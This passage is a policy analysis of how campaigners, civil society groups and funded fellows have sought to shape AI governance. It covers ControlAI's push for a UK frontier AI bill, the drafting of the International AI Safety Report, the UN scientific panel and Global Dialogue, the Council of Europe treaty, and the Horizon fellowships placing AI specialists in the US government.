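According to its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI has also drafted its own bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, and it is looking for an MP to introduce the bill.

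### The bill Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto made the promise that ControlAI's statement refers to, pledging binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws. A year after taking office, the government had not even published a consultation (City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*). In November 2025 a Conservative peer, Lord Holmes, was still asking when the consultation and the bill would appear (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

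By the autumn of 2026, ministers were sending mixed signals about whether they would legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech on 12 October (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). At the Labour conference shortly before, he had refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought he was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but training itself is not banned.

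The government did seek one significant power that month. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to amend in March, giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarised the bill on 30 November. It listed new duties for data centres, 24-hour reporting of serious attacks and tougher fines, but not this power.

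The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British controls on AI, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. Its list also covered mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop dangerous systems.

Burnham used language very similar to the campaigners' when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself beyond human control, and proposed international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). He created a cabinet committee on AI but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

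Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law outright. He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said a law could make the country lose access to the best models. Officials also feared that a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute lose its early access to American systems, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind the November report, countered that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. The disagreement is over whether developers would give up British customers to avoid a compulsory version of tests they already allow voluntarily. Nobody has tried it, and Reynolds's fear is more plausible for a medium-sized market than for the EU.

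In early December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the manifesto, no government bill on frontier AI was before Parliament. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes ministers as focused on an international agreement instead.

### What the signatures achieved

ControlAI has not achieved what its statement asks for, and its recruitment figures are weak evidence of whether it will. lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient. Four of the nine campaigns sought a particular law or vote. The table counts only ControlAI's Westminster signatories, to match the other campaigns.

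| Campaign and its aim | Signatories | Duration | Per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: binding rules for powerful AI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 | No government bill |
| Zero Hour: a climate and nature law | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 45 | Bill not passed |
| People's Pledge: an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | Referendum held in 2016 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask: a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

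By this count, ControlAI recruited more slowly than the People's Pledge, although that campaign began with a sympathetic press, 61% public support and well-connected leaders. All eight comparison campaigns were also well known and relatively successful, so they can't show how often signature drives fail.

The signatures may show little commitment. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, but for a Labour MP the only policy in the statement was already in the party's manifesto. Sobel's amendment was a stronger test of commitment, and 12 MPs signed it, at most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed the statement. The supporters also tend to be people who no longer make government policy. Viscount Camrose, for example, was minister for AI until 2024, before the campaign began.

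The campaigners say a signature is only meant as a first step, and Sobel's progress from supporter to sponsor of a bill shows that it can be. Signatures that commit MPs to little have also accompanied a real victory. In the Big Ask campaign, 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a notice of support that the Commons almost never debates, and they got their law. But around 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and a coalition of more than 100 organisations backed the campaign. ControlAI has nothing on that scale. Polls show wide support for AI rules, but few voters rank the subject first.

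ControlAI also lobbies people with limited power over the legislative timetable. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers disclosed at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. As lgonza acknowledges, meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. But the imbalance means that the people who decide whether to introduce a bill hear far more from its likely opponents than from ControlAI.

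ControlAI has a stronger claim to have helped put superintelligence on the parliamentary agenda than to have changed the government's language. The January debate and the March amendment came before the break-ins of July 2026, so those incidents cannot explain them. The later shift in the government's language has too many other possible causes to be credited to the campaign. Burnham's office attributed his view to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and he spoke just after a cyberattack on the government's welfare department that he believed AI tools had enabled. The institute had written to him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for independent testing the same week. Any of these would probably influence a prime minister more than a backbencher's signature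 would.

### Extinction and present harms

Critics have objected since 2023 that warnings of extinction distract from the people AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers responded to the pause letter within days, arguing that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Breese describes British legislators as facing the same dilemma in 2026, when the harms that had already happened included damage to mental health and a false AI intelligence report.

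Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once. The best test of this supports him, at least on public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

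The experiment doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, because parliamentary time is limited in a way that worry is not. But the predicted crowding out is hard to find in Britain. The government acted on present harms, banning the use of AI to create intimate images of people without their consent and announcing a social media ban for under-16s, while the promised frontier bill failed to appear.

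The two causes sometimes come up together in Parliament. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 a peer used a Lords question on superintelligence to ask when Britain would ratify a Council of Europe treaty requiring AI to be compatible with human rights. The minister replied by talking about international leadership. The Commons committee likewise covered liability, redress and digital rights in the same report as the power to stop a dangerous system. Incident reporting or a right to inspect models could serve both groups. A ban on superintelligence would do little for someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot, and campaigners who make it their main demand strengthen the critics' case.

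## Civil society in the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations process

When Andy Burnham warned Parliament about AI, his office credited the AI Security Institute and company heads, not campaigners. Governments tend to trust expert evidence more than petitions, so some outsiders help write the evidence, and others seek seats at the international meetings where governments discuss it. Both have become easier since 2023, but they give outsiders little control over what governments agree to.

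### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused mainly on the most advanced systems. Its declaration said that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" (quoted in the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) and gave misuse, control and cybersecurity as examples. It also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The word "safety" then disappeared from the main title, with Paris hosting an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

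More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including China and the US, although the US had refused to sign the Paris declaration. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe the New Delhi declaration's themes as sovereignty, wider access to AI resources and innovation that suits local needs. They criticise it for not addressing human rights and not setting up a way to track its voluntary commitments.

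The summits' agenda would probably have shifted toward equity and sovereignty much as it did without any pressure from nonprofits. India was the first host from the Global South, the developing countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere, and its government had its own reasons to want cheaper access to AI. Each host can also pick a new theme, because the summits have no permanent secretariat or governing framework. Hickok and colleagues think that wider participation by researchers and nonprofits helped to bring about the shift, and nonprofits may have helped.

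Few civil society groups attended the Bletchley summit, but access improved at later ones. The French organisers gave civil society groups places on a steering committee and working groups but restricted entry to the main summit. India put civil society sessions on the official programme and opened the summit to the public, but kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite nonprofits to speak but not to set the agenda or make decisions. Hickok and colleagues organise civil society events around these summits, so they have a stake in the issue.

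### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement that year. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

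Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then assemble a full draft and send it to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

| Group | Members in 2026 | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and writers | Bengio and 33 named writers | Full discretion |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies | "Technical feedback only" |
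| Civil society reviewers | 30 organisations | Comments, which the writers use "where appropriate" |
| Industry reviewers | 18 companies | The same |

Under this process, reviewers have no vote and cannot block a finding. The writers have no stated duty to answer criticism, whereas a US agency must do so when it publishes a final rule. Reviewers also cannot secure a policy recommendation, because the report makes none. Governments have unusually little control as well. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but they do not approve the findings of this report. Bengio's writers can therefore publish a finding that a government dislikes, but that government can also ignore it more easily.

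Civil society reviewers outnumber companies 30 to 18. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association, so 29 to 19 is a fairer count. Either count is a weak measure of whose comments matter, because the industry list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which know things about their own models that no nonprofit can check.

Civil society has more influence on the report through its writers. About a dozen of the 33 work at think tanks and independent research groups, and none is listed as affiliated with an AI developer. Five organisations supplied both a writer and a review: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. Several of these specialise in severe risks. Reviewers such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation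 work more on AI's present effects, but large rights groups such as Amnesty International and Access Now are not on the list of reviewers.

The second edition also covers fewer of the issues that rights groups work on. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. Bengio says this change followed extensive consultation, and he expected a new United Nations panel to cover the broader concerns.

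Some of the report's sponsors moved away from the original purpose of Bletchley even as the report moved closer to it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote a foreword about prosperity, trust and adoption that does not contain the word "risk". His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose country hosted the "Impact" summit, addressed safety more directly. He recommended tests of models and commitments to act if a model crosses a danger threshold, but he also widened the subject by tying safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

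### Does the report reach the rules?

The International AI Safety Report is meant to inform policy without recommending any, so its success depends on whether governments use it. There is some second-hand evidence that they do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy experts in July 2026. According to the summary, the incident-reporting provisions in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, draw on the international report and on a report the state commissioned. Participants also said that the international report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. Campaigners have also used the report in arguments over European drafts.

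The speakers were anonymous, so nobody can ask them how they knew. The Chinese wording may also be a coincidence, since "misuse" and "malfunction" are fairly obvious ways to divide the subject. The Californian link is more plausible because it concerns one law and a short chain of documents.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's process began with the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement in which governments promised to set up an AI science panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance. Before its adoption, more than 350 civil society organisations complained about short notice and purely virtual consultations in the talks. Afterwards, 26 groups objected to a "lack of robust civil society engagement", according to Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025).

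The UN then invited comments on how the two bodies should work. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) answers a questionnaire that the UN sent out in late 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) commented on the first draft of the resolution, so its requests can be compared with the final text. Governments adopted that text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025.

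The Oxford group proposed that the panel time its annual report for the yearly meeting. The resolution requires the panel to present the report there, but the first draft already asked the panel to present its findings at the meeting, so the match is not evidence of the group's influence. The group also proposed extra reports on timely topics. The resolution allows the panel to add "thematic briefs", which may partly reflect that proposal or may just have been an obvious provision to include. The resolution does not include the group's third proposal, an advisory council to review the annual report.

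Governments disagreed mainly over their own access to the panel. Developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any such channel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 members, considering governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel's remit excludes military AI.

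The Secretary-General chose his list from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close ties to state institutions, including a state-owned bank (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

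Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. They declined to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown it was independent. The panel's report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what terms. Candidates had disclosed their interests to the UN, but the public could not read the declarations. The report also said that "no member endorses every point" without explaining where members disagreed. Tucker and colleagues added that none of this is evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum supported the idea of the panel and had sat on the UN body that recommended creating it.

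They also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got more space than the harms of existing systems, and observed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio had narrowed his report partly because the UN panel would cover the broader harms. If the panel also gives those harms little coverage, rights groups' concerns will have lost space in both documents. Participants in the July discussion noticed that the two reports agreed on many risks, but Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

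### What civil society could do in Geneva

The yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Estimates of attendance range from the co-chairs' figure of 2,200, given in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 3,000 in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* and more than 4,200 in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

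Civil society groups could send written submissions during six months of consultations and sign up in advance to speak in thematic sessions. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions from all kinds of participants. A few civil society groups had prominent slots. For example, the Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network, gave a keynote address in the closing plenary (APC (2026)). But civil society groups had few chances to talk to governments directly, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote together. The coalitions also thought women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented.

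The Geneva meeting produced no negotiated text. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, and the coalitions published their requests for it on 31 July. They wanted the summary to make a "precautionary approach" the baseline for developing and using AI, state that international human rights law already applies to AI, and call for bans or moratoria on some uses. These uses ranged from biometric mass surveillance and social scoring to systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the list covered both present and catastrophic harms.

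The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout AI's life cycle; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of them includes a ban on a particular use of AI.

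According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and govern AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Two of the four points include capacity-building, and none is mainly about the safety of advanced systems. On a simple measure of preference attainment, meaning how closely the outcome matches what a group wanted, governments did better than the groups that ranked safety first. This is unsurprising, since the resolution had already tied the Dialogue to sustainable development and closing digital divides.

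The human rights point is closer to what civil society wanted, and some important governments had not asked for it. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights. But the resolution had put human rights on the agenda a year before the coalitions wrote their requests, so the co-chairs would very likely have included them anyway.

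### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

Civil society had more difficulty taking part in negotiations on a treaty that does bind the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law between 2022 and 2024. Nonprofits had observer status on the negotiating committee. In January 2023, the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to states that might join the treaty. According to press reports at the time, the US had asked for this to keep its negotiating positions from becoming public. Nonprofits could still attend the full committee's meetings and comment on the resulting drafts, but they could not follow the bargaining over each clause.

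Their main demand was that the treaty bind companies as fully as public authorities. The US and several other governments wanted it to cover only the public sector, or to let countries choose whether to include companies. The final text, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private companies, each country must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty also lets countries exempt activities that protect national security.

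The closed drafting group probably made this result easier to reach, because governments could weaken clauses without campaigners watching. Open drafting would not necessarily have bound companies, since governments would still have made the decision and the US could have refused to sign a stronger text. It is also unclear how much credit nonprofits deserve for the partial coverage of companies, because the EU too had resisted leaving out the private sector.

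The contrast with Geneva fits a broader pattern described by participants in workshops that Renaissance Numérique held in 2024. They observed that non-binding events tend to be more open to civil society than government decisions, although they counted the early AI summits as exceptions. They also thought civil society has the most power when an issue first reaches the agenda and when a finished policy is reviewed, and the least when officials approve the text.

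### Attendance, influence and the Citizens' Track

Critics of these forums argue that attending them doesn't necessarily give civil society influence, and can even help governments that intend to ignore what they hear. Renaissance Numérique warns that consulting civil society can give a decision "a varnish of democracy". On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, 180 people met at the UN's offices in Geneva to discuss how outsiders could take part. Seventy came from civil society and only 19 from governments, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Participants complained that nobody could tell how stakeholders' contributions shaped the outcome.

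The case for the UN forums rests partly on their membership, since most countries have had no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's advantage is that every country takes part on formally equal terms, though he concedes that this makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. The alternatives are often worse for civil society. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed AI regulation over a working lunch with technology executives. A small nonprofit in Nairobi is unlikely to be invited to such a meeting, but it can send a submission to the UN.

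The *Citizens' Track* is meant to give members of the public a more reliable route into these meetings. Its organisers developed the idea at a symposium alongside the New Delhi summit and launched it in Geneva on 7 July 2026. They want to support hundreds of community assemblies around the world, where people learn about AI and discuss what they want from it. They also want the organisers of official forums to create "docking points", where decision-makers commit to hearing and engaging with the results (Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*). Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar climate track, which campaigners launched at the COP30 conference in 2025, as a source of lessons.

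Belgium tried something like one of these assemblies in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty people, drawn from 16,000 random invitations, met over three weekends and produced nine messages on subjects including jobs, monopolies and the environment. The panel shows that ordinary people can discuss AI policy in some detail. It is much weaker evidence for Davies's larger claim that public participation can overcome "geopolitical and corporate gridlock", because that would require governments to change their positions in response to an assembly's conclusions.

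The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its task is more ambitious than the first Dialogue's, because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Under the resolution, they are to take stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments take part in the consultations on the text. An assembly's proposal would therefore need a friendly delegation to argue for it.

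## Horizon fellowships and the placing of AI specialists in the US government

Civil society groups could comment on the UN's drafts, but only governments negotiated the text. In Washington, by contrast, a nonprofit can pay the salary of someone who works full-time in the office that writes a bill. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known programme placing AI specialists this way. Its fellows have access to lawmakers, but there is very little public evidence of what they have changed.

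### Why government is short of AI staff

Irwin reported in October 2026 that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI (*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…*, 2026). Committee staff provide most of the technical knowledge, and each member's own staff adapt the committee briefings to the member's priorities. The majority party hires most of these committee experts. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, sits on none of the committees most relevant to AI legislation, so he decided to recruit an AI fellow himself.

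Federal agencies have the same problem. In mid-2026 the White House gave new work on AI security to several of them, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks. The agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* Horizon was recruiting for a new fellowship at the time, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. But the government was also looking for outsiders. It was expanding Tech Force, which brings in technologists for limited terms, and planning a reserve of vetted AI experts. The federal AI testing centre had already sought guest researchers and nonprofit partners, according to ExecutiveGov.

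Pay is part of the reason for the shortage. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, also blames hiring habits. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that when he was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, hiring technical people with no policy experience felt risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

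### How the fellowship works

Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience. Those who succeed train part-time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos. They then spend about two months finding a host. Fellows choose which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all of them find a place. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives these terms for the 2027 cohort:

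| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Congress, executive branch, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Congress, executive branch, think tanks |

Horizon pays each fellow's salary, and the host supervises and directs the work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows this way, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). A fellow can therefore work on whatever the host assigns, including bills in which Horizon's donors have an interest.

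More than 80 Horizon Institute for Public Service fellows had taken up full-time posts by early 2026, and the institute was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest cohort so far. These fellows include biotechnology specialists and people at think tanks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats by about late 2025. Others had gone to the White House, the defence and commerce departments, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

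Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. These careers are probably the programme's most lasting effect, since alumni can influence policy for decades after a one-year fellowship. But "policy" includes jobs at think tanks, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni work for the government.

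Not every fellow is a technical expert. In 2025 an economics graduate went straight from college to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as an AI policy fellow, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*. His earlier work on Capitol Hill may have been more useful to the committee than a computer science degree. For 2027, Horizon has limited junior fellows to placements at think tanks.

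### What a fellow can do to a text

Fellows do much the same work as other staff. Those from TechCongress, an older programme, staff hearings, do research, and write letters and memos. Before a hearing, a fellow might brief the member on how companies test their models, then draft questions that push a chief executive to commit to something on the record. Before a markup, a fellow might propose edits to the bill's text, such as replacing a vague duty to "ensure safety" with a duty to run a particular test by a particular date.

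The member of Congress decides whether to use a fellow's work, and the bill carries the member's name. Other people then rewrite the bill. A former legislative fellow recalls in Stanford FSI's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* that legislation rarely ends up as its first drafters imagined it. A fellow's sentence could therefore shape a negotiation without appearing in the final law.

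Most of the evidence about particular fellows concerns export controls on advanced chips. In its profiles, Horizon credits one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with "supporting export controls" and describes another's research on the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. The profiles show what the fellows worked on but don't identify any wording that changed.

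The most suggestive case is the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the legislation and got no reply. Even if the fellow drafted the bill, Banks might well have introduced something similar without them, because national security hawks also favour export controls.

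In October 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation think tank and a former Horizon adviser, said at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Matheny had an obvious reason to impress his staff, but he named specific policies that RAND had influenced, and no one has publicly done that for a Horizon fellow.

### The Politico investigation

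The fellowship became controversial in October 2023, when Politico investigated its links to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The grant-maker's main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

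According to Lazzaro's summary of the investigation, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

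Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would constrain technology companies. They also saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has accused the AI industry of inserting its own staffers into Congress.

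In November 2023 Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start, though Open Philanthropy had incubated it and provided almost $3 million for the first class. He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who appeared to want particular policy outcomes.

That policy would stop a donor who wanted votes for a licensing bill, but not one who wanted more people who understand AI in government because he expected them to worry about it. Recruitment can also favour people who worry about AI. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, files the programme under "Global catastrophic risks", which probably attracts applicants who already worry about such risks. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, but it can only choose from the people who apply.

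Other evidence suggests that the fellows are a mixed group. Zwetsloot's examples of their work included auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation.

Open Philanthropy named the AI fellow in Heinrich's office on its website and described his work for the Senate AI Caucus, although Lazzaro called the operation covert. The investigation established that one funder had paid for people close to most of the senators leading on AI. It is weaker evidence that those people set the senators' priorities, because senators who already lead on AI have the most use for an AI fellow. Washington also did not become preoccupied with catastrophe, since few of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined mentioned AI pursuing its own goals.

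### Older fellowships, loans and industry advisers

Outside-funded staff were a normal part of Congress long before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists there since 1973. TechCongress placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*, and divides its fellows equally between the parties. Horizon's 2026 cohort is more than twice as large, but Horizon also places fellows in agencies and think tanks. Horizon was controversial mainly because of its funder, which also had views about AI and paid for research on it.

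Universities can also lend their staff to the government. Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's CSET, worked on AI in the Biden White House under the same 1970 law. Georgetown continued to pay him, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Taxpayers therefore covered his salary, so one of the objections to Horizon's model doesn't apply to him. The concern about his background remains, because CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy.

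People from industry often enter government at a higher level, with far more power than a fellow who drafts questions for a single senator. The investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sit on the president's science council. David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, co-chairs it. According to Horizon's guide, Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the 2026 executive order on AI security.

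Zwetsloot argues that former employees of AI companies can be among their sharpest critics. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic supports his claim. However, a fellow who hopes to return to a company has less freedom to criticise it.

### Dependence on a few funders

Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings.

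| Funder | Grants, 2022–2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, Moskovitz and his wife's foundation | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 22% |
| Eight others | $4.3 million | 14% |

The second and third funders on this list pass on other people's money, and the filings don't have to include the original donors' names. Nearly half of the total therefore came from sources the public can't identify, so Moskovitz's true share could be higher than 39%.

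The same fortune supports much of the surrounding field. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and both Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes used to work at CSET. A fellow who wants a second opinion on a bill may well call a think tank with the same main donor, and if the two agree, the senator may assume that their views are independent.

A dominant funder can influence groups without giving them instructions. Groups that will need another grant next year have a reason to avoid positions that might lose them one, and they are vulnerable if the funder changes its priorities. But there are few easy alternatives. AI companies could afford to replace the money, but their conflict of interest would be much plainer. Congress could hire its own experts but mostly hasn't. Zwetsloot himself calls fellowships "not a long-term solution by themselves".

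In September 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI, about 33 times the grants Horizon received in those three years. AI developers and investors, meanwhile, had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

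### The attacks of 2026

Mizell's article was one of several attacks on this network in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked groups that warn about AI to Anthropic's supporters. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a premeditated effort by funders, nonprofits and political committees to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

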